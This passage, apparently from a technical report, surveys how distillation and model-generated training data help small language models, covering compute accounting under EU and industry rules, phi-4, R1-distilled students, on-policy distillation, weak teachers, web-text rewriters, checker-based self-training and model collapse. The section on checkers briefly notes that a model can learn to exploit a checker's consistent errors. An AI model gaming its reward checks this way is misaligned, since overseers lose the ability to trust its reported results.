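Regulators who set compute thresholds have to decide how much of the teacher's compute to count towards the student. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build the most advanced models, recommends treating separately trained models as one only if developers later train them together. A chat model and a safety filter that were never trained together would each have their own compute total. The brief doesn't mention teachers or distillation, but by this definition a finished teacher is a separate model, so its compute would not count towards the student.

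Another of the Frontier Model Forum's recommendations suggests a different answer. It would leave out the compute for discarded versions of a model, because the final model doesn't explicitly include information from them. A distilled student contains information from its teacher, so the same reasoning would support counting the teacher's compute. Codistillation is unclear even under the definition of a single model, because the two models train at the same time.

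The brief also allows approximations that change the total by less than 5%. For a student the size of Qwen2.5-32B, the compute R1 needs to generate its 4 billion tokens would fall far below that limit. Running the 70-billion-parameter teacher over the small student's text would exceed it, because that takes nearly eight times as much compute as training the student.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) depart from the usual practice of counting only the student's own training. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, providers must count pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. For a distilled model, they must also include the compute of the original model, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on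 obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

According to the European Commission, a model that can generate language counts as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds $10^{23}$ FLOP. An earlier draft suggested $10^{22}$ (Orrick, *EU Commission*, 2025). Above $10^{25}$ FLOP, the law presumes that a model poses a systemic risk and places further duties on its provider, who can contest the presumption.

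The 3-billion-parameter student's own training compute, $1.8\times10^{22}$ FLOP, would fall below the final threshold for a general-purpose model. Adding the teacher's compute brings the total to $6.5\times10^{24}$ FLOP, well above that threshold but still below the one for systemic risk. If the teacher had used more than $10^{25}$ FLOP, even a tiny student would be presumed to pose a systemic risk.

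Counting the teacher's full training compute toward every student makes sense if the aim is to find models that may have a large model's abilities. But adding up these totals would overstate how much compute an industry has spent, because the sum would include a teacher's training run ten times if it had ten students.

Text from a stronger model, which could count as either distillation or synthetic data, is the difficult case. For a student of R1, counting the compute used to train the original model adds more than ten thousand times as much as counting only the compute used to generate the text. If the teacher is a closed commercial model, the student's developer can estimate the compute for generating the text from the number of tokens, but usually has no reliable figure for the teacher's training.

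## What small models trained on model-generated data have gained

The formula from Busbridge and colleagues provides little information about students whose teachers had better data than the students did. Most commercial small models are such students, so their results are the best evidence of how much a teacher with better data helps. But few of these models have a close counterpart trained without a teacher, and some comparisons isolate the teacher's contribution much better than others.

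| Student | Teacher | What the teacher supplied | Student's own training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| phi-4, 14B (Microsoft) | GPT-4o | Synthetic text, judgements of answers | $8\times10^{23}$ FLOP |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (DeepSeek) | DeepSeek-R1 | Written answers | $3.5\times10^{24}$ FLOP |
| Qwen3-8B (Alibaba) | Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B-A22B | Answers, then token probabilities | $1.7\times10^{24}$ FLOP |
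| Olmo 3 32B (Ai2) | A mix of open and closed models | Reasoning traces | $1.1\times10^{24}$ FLOP |

The compute figures are estimates by the usual rule, assuming 18 trillion tokens for Qwen2.5-32B, and nearly all of each total is pre-training.

### Pre-training on a teacher's text

Microsoft's Phi models are the best-known attempt to build small models largely from synthetic text. *QVAC Genesis III* (2026), a paper on a newer synthetic corpus for science and mathematics, counts them among the first to show that billions of synthetic tokens can make a small model competitive with much larger ones. Abdin, Eldan and colleagues write in *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) that the earlier Phi models largely distilled GPT-4. Phi-3 trained mostly on filtered web pages and switched to mostly synthetic text near the end of training. For phi-4, synthetic text and rewritten web pages made up 55% of the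 training tokens.

To produce this text, the developers picked passages from web pages, books and code, and had a model turn them into exercises, discussions and worked problems. They also collected questions from websites and forums and generated several answers to each. They dropped questions whose answers all agreed as too easy, and those whose answers were entirely inconsistent as too hard or unclear. They treated the most common answer to each remaining question as correct.

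Abdin and colleagues argue that model-generated text is easier to learn from than human writing. A person's solution to a mathematics problem may open with the final answer, which a model can't predict at that point. A model's solution has no such jumps, because the model predicted each token from the ones before it.

The "Phi-4 Technical Report" compares data mixtures on smaller models trained on 1 trillion tokens, varying three-quarters of the data. Filling that share with synthetic text, instead of splitting it equally among synthetic text, web pages and rewritten pages, raised the MATH score by 9.4 points and the average over eight tests by 3 points. Every reported mixture contained some of the teacher's text, so these runs can't show how phi-4 would have performed without it.

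The finished phi-4 beat GPT-4o on GPQA's science questions by 56.1% to 50.6%, and on MATH by 80.4% to 74.6%. GPT-4o did better on the other 11 tests in the comparison. Phi-4 could get ahead on some subjects because its developers did more than copy GPT-4o's answers. They kept answers that several attempts agreed on and code that passed its tests. They also had a model finish solutions many times from each point to find single tokens that sharply changed the chance of a correct result, then trained phi-4 to prefer the better token.

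Google's Gemma models, which learn by matching a teacher's probabilities, are harder to judge. In *Qwen3 Technical Report*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) report that Gemma 3 27B scored lower than Qwen2.5-32B before post-training, with 78.7% against 83.3% on MMLU and 51.8% against 57.7% on MATH. After post-training, Gemma scored higher on a 500-question version of MATH, with 90.0% against 84.6%, so its lead came from post-training. This fits the earlier finding that matching a teacher's probabilities gains little in a long pre-training run, but the two models also differ in size and data.

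Alibaba used its Qwen2.5 models to write trillions of tokens of textbooks, questions and code for Qwen3's pre-training. Yang and colleagues report that each Qwen3 base model roughly matches a Qwen2.5 model about twice its size. Qwen3-32B, for example, matches Qwen2.5-72B. The smaller models take less compute to run, but they saved little or no training compute because Qwen3 trained on 36 trillion tokens, twice as many as Qwen2.5. Training Qwen3-32B took only about 11% less compute than training Qwen2.5-72B, and training Qwen3-8B took slightly more than training Qwen2.5-14B, the model it matches.

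The exception is Qwen3-30B-A3B, which Scher estimated had used an eleventh of the training compute of Qwen2.5-72B. Yang and colleagues found that their mixture-of-experts models used a fifth as many active parameters to match dense models trained on the same pre-training data. The design alone could therefore account for a factor of about 5 in the reduction in compute, leaving a factor of roughly 2 for better data, teacher models and everything else.

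### Learning to reason from R1

DeepSeek's students give a clearer view of what a teacher adds, because Alibaba finished the same Qwen2.5-32B base model in its own way. DeepSeek fine-tuned that base on answers R1 had written, which the newsletter Ahead of AI says is not distillation in the traditional sense. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, tested both versions:

| Test | Alibaba's version | DeepSeek's version, taught by R1 |
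|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 80.2 | 92.6 |
| AIME 2025 (a harder school contest) | 13.4 | 56.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 49.9 | 79.5 |
| GPQA (science) | 44.6 | 61.8 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 81.9 | 78.7 |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 28.0 | 26.7 |

The gains in mathematics and programming are very large for so little extra training. Part of the improvement comes from the student reasoning at length before it answers, which takes more compute on every question. The R1 student also got worse at some things. On Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended requests, Yang and colleagues measured a score of 60.8 for it and 74.5 for Alibaba's version.

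### Distillation compared with reinforcement learning

R1's ability to reason came mainly from reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek first trained a version called R1-Zero from its own large base model, without showing it any worked examples. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and a program gave each answer a reward $r_i$ for being correct and following the required format. The training method, GRPO, compared each reward with the others in the group:

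$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}.$$

Training then made the tokens of an answer more likely if $A_i$ was positive and less likely if it was negative. If all 16 answers fail in the same way, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that question, so a weak model can waste a lot of compute. R1-Zero started from a strong model, and over about 5.3 million answers its score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

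DeepSeek also applied reinforcement learning directly to Qwen2.5-32B, but distilling R1 into the same base model worked better. The distilled model scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, 94.3% on MATH and 62.1% on GPQA. DeepSeek concluded that the reasoning patterns larger models discover are crucial for improving smaller ones. If so, distillation can pass an ability to smaller models with little compute, but only after someone has trained a large model by reinforcement learning.

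*Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) fine-tuned the Qwen2.5-32B base model on R1's answers to only 920 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023. The resulting model beat the best models that others had trained by reinforcement learning alone, which had typically used orders of magnitude more problems and compute. It did so on three mathematics contests (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT) and on GPQA, a science benchmark. Because the training problems were all mathematics, the GPQA result suggests that the student learned a more general way of reasoning.

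However, reinforcement learning can also work well at this size. Alibaba trained QwQ-32B with two stages of reinforcement learning, first for correct answers and then for readability, without fine-tuning it on worked examples beforehand. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Compact Reasoning*, the result rivals the much larger R1. DeepSeek's comparison therefore shows that distillation beat one attempt at reinforcement learning, and a longer or better run might have matched distillation.

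Alibaba's comparison for Qwen3 is more useful because it reports the cost. Alibaba first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on answers from larger Qwen3 models, then continued in two different ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was on-policy distillation, in which the student writes an answer and the teacher scores every token of it. A common form of the loss is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_a q_t(a)\,\log\frac{q_t(a)}{p_t(a)},$$

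where $q_t(a)$ and $p_t(a)$ are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to token $a$ at position $t$. Because the student wrote the answer, the teacher's corrections apply to mistakes the student actually makes.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the advantage of on-policy distillation over reinforcement learning to the student getting more information from each answer. Reinforcement learning gives the student one reward for a whole answer, which may be thousands of tokens long, whereas on-policy distillation gives it feedback on each token.

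| Training after the first stage | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0 | 42.8 | 92.4 | 42.0 | 55.6 | – |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 55.5 | 94.8 | 52.9 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| On-policy distillation | 74.4 | 65.5 | 97.0 | 60.3 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

Distillation did better than reinforcement learning on every test, with a tenth of the GPU-hours. Yang and colleagues also think it enabled the student to solve problems it couldn't solve before. They let the model try each AIME problem 64 times and measured the share of problems it solved at least once. After distillation, that share rose from 90.0% to 93.3% for 2024 and from 83.3% to 86.7% for 2025, while reinforcement learning left both unchanged. But each year's AIME has only 30 problems, so each increase amounts to one more problem solved.

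The GPU-hours don't include training the teacher, and Yang and colleagues don't say whether they include running it. For each token, an 8-billion-parameter student needs about 16 billion FLOP to generate it and 48 billion to learn from it, and a 32-billion-parameter teacher needs another 64 billion to score it. If the 1,800 hours exclude running the teacher, adding it would roughly double them, and the total would still be only a fifth of that for reinforcement learning.

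If the teacher's training is counted, distillation used more compute than it saved. Phi-4's training took 21 days on 1,920 H100 chips, or about 970,000 GPU-hours, according to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025). At the same rate, pre-training Qwen3-32B would have taken around 8 million GPU-hours. Distillation saved about 16,000 hours on the 8-billion-parameter student, so it would take about 500 such students to save as many hours as the teacher's pre-training took, and Alibaba distilled six. However, Alibaba also released Qwen3-32B as a product, so it would have used most of those hours anyway.

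Researchers have since used the method with smaller teachers. *Does On-Policy Distillation Need to Complete Every Rollout?* (2026) reports that a 1.7-billion-parameter base model trained with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher improved its mathematics score from 11.7% to 30.1% in 250 training steps, reaching 24.1% by step 50. *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) distilled Qwen3-30B-A3B into students with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. This teacher uses about 3 billion parameters per token, so it needs less compute to score a token than the 4-billion-parameter student needs to generate one.

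### Tracing the teacher's contribution

Every baseline in these comparisons also relied on other models. Alibaba used QwQ-32B to write the first reasoning examples for its largest Qwen3 models, which it then used to train the smaller ones. Models trained on other models' output are also used to generate new training data. For *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025), Nvidia used phi-4 to write mathematical dialogues and Qwen3-30B-A3B to translate questions into other languages, so some of what its model learned may have come from GPT-4o through phi-4.

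Olmo 3 is one of the few strong models for which outsiders can check this, because Ai2 published the training data, code and intermediate versions from every stage. Ai2 added models' reasoning traces near the end of base training and again in fine-tuning, and anyone with enough compute could remove them and retrain the model. Ai2 also made 7-billion-parameter versions that skip fine-tuning and go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, but that base model was already trained on reasoning traces.

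The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model was trained on about 6 trillion tokens, a sixth of Qwen3's total. Because Qwen3-32B is the same size, Olmo 3 also used about a sixth of the pre-training compute. Its latest version, Olmo 3.1 Think, scores 78.1% on AIME 2025 to Qwen3-32B's 70.9%, but 57.5% on GPQA to Qwen3-32B's 67.3%. The compute saving can't be attributed to having a teacher, though, because Qwen3 was also trained on synthetic data.

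Ettinger and colleagues put the cost of training the original Olmo 3 Think at \$2.75 million, for 56 days on 1,024 H100 chips, with about 47 days for base training and 9 for post-training. These figures don't include the further reinforcement learning for version 3.1 or the models that wrote the traces.

### How much the smallest students keep

DeepSeek trained students of several sizes on R1's answers, so their scores show how the benefit changes with size. Epoch AI lists the results:

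| Model | Active parameters | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student keeps most of R1's score on MATH but only about a third of it on AIME. On GPQA, where guessing among four options gives a score of 25%, the smallest student's lead over guessing is about a fifth of R1's.

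The compute saved depends just as much on the test. The 1.5-billion-parameter student scored slightly higher on MATH than the 80.0% that Abdin and colleagues measured for Qwen2.5-72B, a model 48 times its size. On GPQA, the smallest student to match the larger model's 49.0% had 7 billion parameters. If all the Qwen2.5 models trained on the same number of tokens, the saving in pre-training compute is about 48-fold on MATH and tenfold on GPQA. These figures exclude the teacher's compute, and the models were not tested under identical conditions. Ho doubts that a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad range of abilities.

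Better pre-training and teaching can move these limits. Qwen3-4B, with about a quarter of the pre-training compute of DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student, scored 73.8% on AIME 2024. Qwen3-1.7B scored 48.3%, well above DeepSeek's smallest student. But Qwen3-4B scored lower than the 32-billion-parameter student on GPQA, with 55.9%. Phi models also do worse at small sizes. Phi-4-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, scored 25.2% on GPQA, no better than guessing.

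### Factual recall

Students gain much less factual knowledge, and sometimes lose some. Abdin and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model on synthetic text alone. It scored 4.9 points higher than phi-3 on MATH but 14.8 points lower on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, and it made up more false statements. When half the training text came from rewritten web pages, the model scored only 7.7 points lower than phi-3 on TriviaQA. A plausible reason is that a few methods solve many mathematics problems, while each fact has to appear somewhere in the text for the model to learn it.

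Microsoft therefore put more ordinary web text into phi-4's final mixture, and after pre-training the model was within a point of phi-3 on TriviaQA. But the finished phi-4 scored 3.0% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, compared with 7.6% for phi-3 and 39.4% for GPT-4o. Some of the drop from phi-3 may be because Microsoft also trained phi-4 to avoid making things up, and a model that declines to answer gets no credit. This training can't explain much of the gap with GPT-4o, since phi-3 was already far behind.

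The same pattern appears in other families. Ettinger and colleagues found that the MATH score rose from 51.5% for Gemma 2 27B to 87.4% for Gemma 3 27B, while both models scored about 30% on PopQA. Between Olmo 2 and Olmo 3.1, the MATH score rose from 49.2% to 96.2% while PopQA fell from 37.2% to 30.9%. These models changed in many ways at once, so the teachers may not be the reason factual knowledge didn't improve. But measuring the gain in training efficiency with mathematics alone would greatly overstate it.

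### Results on new questions

Contests held after a model's training are a good check on Shah's concern about leaked questions and training aimed at particular tests. Abdin and colleagues tested phi-4 on the November 2024 AMC 10 and AMC 12, two American school mathematics contests, after collecting all the training data and fixing the model's settings. Phi-4 outscored much larger models, excluding those that reason at length, so leaked questions can't explain its skill at contest mathematics. Its skill is still fairly narrow. On IFEval, which tests how well models follow instructions, phi-4 scored 63.0%, well below Qwen2.5-14B's 78.7%.

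DeepSeek's students did less well on new questions. DeepSeek released them in January 2025, shortly before that year's AIME, and Yang and colleagues report scores for both years:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Share of score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 70.0 | 12% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 72.6 | 49.6 | 32% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 69.7 | 44.5 | 36% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 50.4 | 27.8 | 45% |
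| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (not taught by R1) | 18.8 | 12.8 | 32% |
| phi-4 | 22.9 | 17.3 | 24% |

The larger students lost far more than R1 did, so their 2024 scores make them look closer to their teacher than they are. It is less clear that distillation caused the larger drops, because Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which was not trained on R1's outputs, lost the same share of its score as the R1 student built on the same base. Something in Qwen2.5's pre-training may have raised both models' 2024 scores, or the 2025 problems may have been harder for weaker models.

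The size of the drop is also uncertain. Ettinger and colleagues tested the 32-billion-parameter student themselves and found a smaller drop, from 70.3% to 56.3%. Even the lower of the two results for 2025, 49.6%, is nearly four times Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's score on the same problems, so most of what the student learned from R1 carried over to questions that could not have been in either model's training data.

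## Whether the teacher has to be stronger than the student

R1's students learned from a much stronger model. Developers at the frontier have no such teacher, so distillation can help them only if a model can also learn from an equal or weaker one. Lu and Liu (2026) tested this in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* by training 24 teachers, in four sizes from 0.7 to 8 billion parameters and on six amounts of text from 10 to 300 billion tokens. They then used each teacher to train a student with 1.7 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu.

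### Equal and weaker teachers

For each teacher, Lu and Liu tried six values of $\lambda$, the weight on matching the teacher's probabilities, and reported the best result. The table shows the average percentage gain in accuracy over 15 tests, compared with the same student trained without a teacher.

| Teacher's training tokens | 0.7B teacher | 1.7B teacher | 3.8B teacher | 8B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
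| 10 billion | −0.5% | −0.4% | −0.8% | 0.9% |
| 30 billion | 1.3% | 1.4% | 2.6% | 4.3% |
| 50 billion | 0.7% | 1.5% | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| 80 billion | 0.9% | 1.8% | 3.6% | 3.9% |
| 100 billion | 0.7% | 1.9% | 3.3% | 3.2% |
| 300 billion | 1.5% | 4.3% | 3.5% | 2.8% |

A teacher with the same size and training budget as the student, differing only in its random seed, raised the student's accuracy by 1.5%. A teacher with 0.7 billion parameters and 30 billion training tokens, fewer of both than the student, raised it by 1.3%. Two teachers tied for the largest gain, 4.3%. One was the student's size but had trained on six times as much text, and the other had 8 billion parameters but had trained on only 30 billion tokens. Training the 8-billion-parameter teacher on more tokens reduced the gain, which is consistent with the capacity gap.

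A weaker teacher can help because two models make different mistakes. Lu and Liu compared the teacher's top ten predicted tokens at each position with those of a student trained alone. At 2–5% of positions, only the teacher's list included the correct token, and distillation lowered the student's perplexity (the exponential of its average loss) by 30–40%. At another 2–4% of positions, only the list from the student trained alone included the correct token, and distillation raised perplexity by 55–65%.

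A weak teacher therefore needs a small $\lambda$, so that its mistakes do less damage. When the student learned only from the identical teacher's probabilities, its accuracy fell by 0.9% instead of rising. The value of $\lambda$ matters less with a strong teacher, which may be why Busbridge and colleagues saw no significant benefit from changing it.

### How much the weak teacher is worth

These effects are small. The student scored 40.1% without a teacher, so a relative gain of 1.5% is about 0.6 percentage points and one of 4.3% is about 1.7. Chance can produce differences of that size. Lu and Liu trained two 3.8-billion-parameter models on 50 billion tokens each, with different seeds, and the models scored 42.9% and 42.2%. Choosing the best of six values of $\lambda$ by test score also makes the gains look larger.

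The result for the small teacher trained on 30 billion tokens is particularly doubtful, because the student became slightly worse at predicting text, both from FineWeb-Edu and from 11 other collections. The 0.7-billion-parameter teacher trained on 300 billion tokens is a better example. It predicted text slightly less well than the student did without a teacher, yet it lowered the student's perplexity on the other collections by 4.4%, compared with 3.5% for the identical teacher. Some of that improvement may come from text the student wasn't trained on, since the teacher and student used different samples of the same dataset.

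At the frontier, the best available teacher is smaller than the student. When every model was trained on 50 billion tokens, an 8-billion-parameter student gained 3.1% in accuracy from an identical teacher and 1.8% from one about half its size, but lost 0.3% with the smallest teacher. Fifty billion tokens is very little for a model that size, and the benefit may shrink with longer training. When Lu and Liu trained both a 1.7-billion-parameter student and its identical teacher on 300 billion tokens, the student gained only 1.0%, though they tried just one value of $\lambda$.

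Lu and Liu compare students trained on the same number of tokens, without counting the teacher's compute. Training the 1.7-billion-parameter student takes about $5.1\times10^{20}$ FLOP. Training an identical teacher takes the same amount, and running it over the student's text takes a third as much, so the total is 2.3 times the compute of training the student alone. That total would be enough to train the student alone on about 117 billion tokens. Lu and Liu's model of the same size, trained without a teacher, scored 41.9% after only 100 billion tokens, a larger improvement than the identical teacher provided.

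A developer gains even less by distilling the teacher that tied for the best result, because anyone who already has that teacher could use it directly. The teacher is the same size as the student, so it takes the same compute to run, and it scored 43.2%, compared with roughly 41.8% for the student.

If a teacher as strong as the student already exists for other reasons, the method adds only the extra third of compute. Judging by the longer runs, using that compute to train on more text would lower perplexity by about as much as the teacher does. The method therefore saves hardly any compute and is most useful to a developer who has run out of good text. It does show that a student can gain from a model no stronger than itself.

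### Small models that rewrite web text

A developer who is short of good text can also have a model rewrite web pages in formats such as tutorials or lists of questions and answers. The page supplies the facts, so the model may not need much knowledge of its own. Three groups tested this by varying the size of the model.

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, used Llama 3 models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters to rewrite the same pages. They mixed the rewritten pages with ordinary web text and trained about 200 students, each with 1 billion parameters, on 5 billion tokens apiece. Students trained with text from the 8-billion-parameter model had a lower loss than those trained with text from the 3-billion-parameter model. Text from the 70-billion-parameter model was no better than text from the 8-billion-parameter one, and was consistently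 worse when the models were told to write clear, well-structured English.

*BeyondWeb* (Maini, Dorna and colleagues, 2025), a study by the data company DatologyAI, found a similar plateau. A 1-billion-parameter student averaged 45.5% on 14 tests when it trained on good web text twice. Replacing the repeat with rewritten text raised this to 47.3% with a 1-billion-parameter rewriter, 48.8% with 3 billion and 49.2% with 8 billion. Among rewriters from four model families, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest benchmark score, 59.6%, but its text produced the best student. Phi-4's text produced the second-best, and Phi-4 scored 66.6%.

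Hugging Face researchers tested the widest range. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, had Google's Gemma 3 models turn web pages into mathematics problems with worked solutions. They trained students of four sizes on 21 billion tokens, half of them rewritten, and averaged the results of 12 tests:

| Student's size | 270M rewriter | 1B rewriter | 4B rewriter | 12B rewriter | 27B rewriter |
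|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 11.0 | 12.1 | 11.5 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 1.2B | 13.8 | 15.3 | 15.1 | 14.7 | 14.8 |
| 2.9B | 13.8 | 16.0 | 14.8 | 16.4 | 15.7 |
| 6.2B | 14.4 | 16.9 | 16.7 | 17.1 | 16.7 |

The smallest rewriter was clearly too weak, but going beyond 1 billion parameters helped little. Harder instructions, however, need a more capable model. When Niklaus and colleagues asked the rewriter to plan and reason before rewriting in the original author's voice, the student scored 14.6 with a 4-billion-parameter rewriter and 13.7 with a 1-billion-parameter one.

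The groups disagree about where the plateau begins, at 1, 3 or 8 billion parameters, perhaps because they used different prompts and Kang and colleagues measured loss instead of test scores. None found that a very large rewriter was worth its compute.

Variety in a teacher's text may matter more than correctness. Niklaus and colleagues compared mathematics problems written by two models with 1.7 billion parameters, Qwen3 and SmolLM2. All 1,000 samples from Qwen3 had a separate problem and solution, while only 68% of SmolLM2's had a complete solution. But students trained on SmolLM2's text performed better. SmolLM2's samples were also more varied. Its most common opening appeared three times, while 115 of Qwen3's samples began with the same words.

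Training a small rewriter for the job also works. In *RePro*, Yu and Xiong (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a 1-billion-parameter rewriter. A 2.8-billion-parameter student trained with its rewritten text scored 36.7 on the DataComp-LM tests, compared with 35.6 when the rewriter was a 70-billion-parameter model without special training, and 35.4 with no rewritten text. Using a 4-billion-parameter rewriter trained in the same way did not improve the student's score further, which was 36.3.

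Rewriting seems to save compute even when the compute it uses is counted. Yu and Xiong rewrote 144 billion tokens and kept the best tenth. At 2 FLOP per parameter for each token read or written, the 1-billion-parameter rewriter needed about $5.8\times10^{20}$ FLOP. Training the student took $9.4\times10^{20}$, for a total of $1.5\times10^{21}$. They also trained the student without rewritten text for half as long again, which brought it to $1.4\times10^{21}$ FLOP, but it still scored only 35.6. By then it had seen the same 14.4 billion tokens almost six times, so this comparison favours rewriting most when good text is scarce. With a 70-billion-parameter rewriter, rewriting would have taken about 43 times as much compute as training the student.

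### Whether small rewriters are really weaker

A small rewriter isn't necessarily a weak teacher. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 rewriter was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which takes roughly $7\times10^{23}$ FLOP, over 20,000 times the compute used to train its students. The rewriting experiments therefore don't show that a lightly trained model can teach a more capable one, but they do show that a developer can get most of the benefit without the strongest model available, so losing access to that model would matter less.

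A rewriter of this size takes very little compute compared with the frontier model it is meant to help. But it is unclear whether the benefit would last as the student becomes much better than the rewriter. Kang and colleagues trained models of up to 3 billion parameters, and their fitted curves suggest that large shares of synthetic text help bigger models less. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), by contrast, reports that a stronger student gained more from its three methods of generating text, even though that student's loss started lower. If the students were only absorbing the generator's knowledge, the stronger one should have gained less.

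Maini and colleagues give another reason to doubt that the teacher's knowledge explains the gains. Models trained on simple summaries of web pages, written by an 8-billion-parameter model, scored 46.7%. Those trained on Cosmopedia, a collection of textbook-style documents that a larger model wrote partly from its own knowledge, scored almost the same, at 47.1%. Maini and colleagues' own mixture of rewriting styles reached 50.4%. These results fit the idea that rewriting mostly makes existing information easier to learn.

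A developer can also avoid outside models and use only its own compute. *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025) starts with a model trained on an ordinary collection of documents. The developer finds pairs of related documents in that collection and trains the model to write one when given the other. The model then writes many new documents, and the developer trains on these together with the originals.

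No model learns everything its training text contains, so a second version of the text may help it learn more of what was already there. The data processing inequality, the result that processing text can't create information about the world that wasn't in it, doesn't rule this out. It does set a limit in the long run, and getting past that limit requires information from outside the text.

### Learning from checked attempts

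A checker can supply that information. In the simplest form of self-training, a model attempts each problem many times, a checker discards the wrong answers, and the developer trains the model on the rest. The checker might compare an answer with a known solution or run a program the model wrote against a set of tests.

Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem 10% of the time. If it makes 16 independent attempts, the chance that at least one is right is

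$$1-0.9^{16}\approx 81\%.$$

When a perfect checker picks out a correct answer from a model's extra attempts, the model and those attempts form a teacher that succeeds eight times as often as the model does with a single attempt. This stronger teacher exists only while the developer pays for the extra attempts, but training passes some of its ability to the model, which then needs fewer attempts.

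That compute is easy to count. If the model has $N$ parameters, each attempt is $n$ tokens long and a fraction $p$ of attempts succeed, finding one correct answer takes $1/p$ attempts on average. Compared with training on that answer once, generating it takes

$$\frac{2Nn/p}{6Nn}=\frac{1}{3p}$$

times as much compute. At a success rate of 10%, this is about 3 times. At 0.1%, it is over 300 times, so self-training becomes very expensive on problems the model can barely solve. It can't begin at all on problems where no attempt succeeds.

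DeepSeek's R1-Zero improved fivefold on AIME 2024 using only its own attempts, right and wrong, and an automatic check. If its roughly 5.3 million answers averaged 10,000 tokens, generating them and training on them once took about $1.6\times10^{22}$ FLOP. This is less than 1% of Epoch AI's estimate for all of R1's training, including the base model.

Most of the compute therefore went into a base model that could already solve some of the problems. DeepSeek had trained that model itself, so it didn't need a stronger reasoning model to get this improvement, although other companies' models may have generated some of the web text in the base model's training data. This is the clearest case of a gain that was not borrowed, and a developer at the frontier could obtain the same kind of gain.

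It is less clear how much of this is new ability. When Qwen3-8B had 64 attempts at each AIME problem, reinforcement learning didn't help it solve any more of them, so the training may mainly have made the model more reliable at problems it could already solve. That is still valuable, and a more reliable model can then work on harder problems.

The checker also has to be very accurate when success is rare. Suppose it accepts every correct answer and wrongly accepts a fraction $f$ of the incorrect ones. The share of accepted answers that are wrong is

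$$\frac{(1-p)f}{p+(1-p)f}.$$

If the checker accepts 1% of wrong answers ($f=1\%$) and the model succeeds 10% of the time, about 8% of the accepted answers are wrong. If the model succeeds 1% of the time, half of them are wrong. The same checker can therefore be good enough for easy problems but too unreliable for hard ones. The checker's errors may also be consistent, in which case training teaches the model to exploit them.

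Contest mathematics and programming have easy, accurate checks, but most writing has none, so Yu and Xiong had to combine several imperfect checks to train their rewriter. A language model scored how much each rewrite improved the quality of the page. To prevent the rewriter from raising that score by changing the content, they also rewarded it for keeping the meaning, the structure and roughly the original length. In their tests, rewriting preserved 95% of a page's key points. However, another model produced the quality score, so part of the teaching again came from an existing model.

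### Training on unchecked output

Without a check, repeated training on model output can make models worse, which is called model collapse. Each model learns from a finite sample of the previous model's text, so it doesn't learn whatever the sample leaves out. Suppose a fact appears once in the original text, and each model repeats facts, on average, as often as it saw them. The chance that the next model's training text omits the fact is about 37%. The chance that it has disappeared for good is 73% after five generations and 84% after ten. Common facts survive much longer, so the early losses are mostly of rare knowledge and unusual ways of writing.

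Experiments have found such damage. According to Yu and Xiong, Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that models degenerate rapidly when each one trains on its predecessor's output. Kang and colleagues report that Dohmatob and colleagues found that even 1% of synthetic text could cause collapse in a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 trained on simple stories. Dohmatob and colleagues' theory suggests that larger models may reduce the problem without removing it. Kang and colleagues reply that the theory relies on highly simplified models and that the language experiments are far from normal pre-training.

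The usual answer to model collapse is to keep the original data. If the original collection makes up half of every generation's training text, any rare fact it contains stays in that text. Developers have no reason to throw away their web text when they generate synthetic text, so the most severe experiments may test something few developers would do.

Pre-training experiments support mixing, at least for one generation. Niklaus and colleagues compared training on rewritten text alone with training on an equal mix of rewritten and original web text:

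| Format of the rewritten text | Rewritten text only | Mixed with original text |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 15.2 | 15.3 |
| Questions and answers | 13.1 | 14.5 |
| Tables | 13.7 | 14.8 |
| Tutorials | 12.3 | 14.3 |

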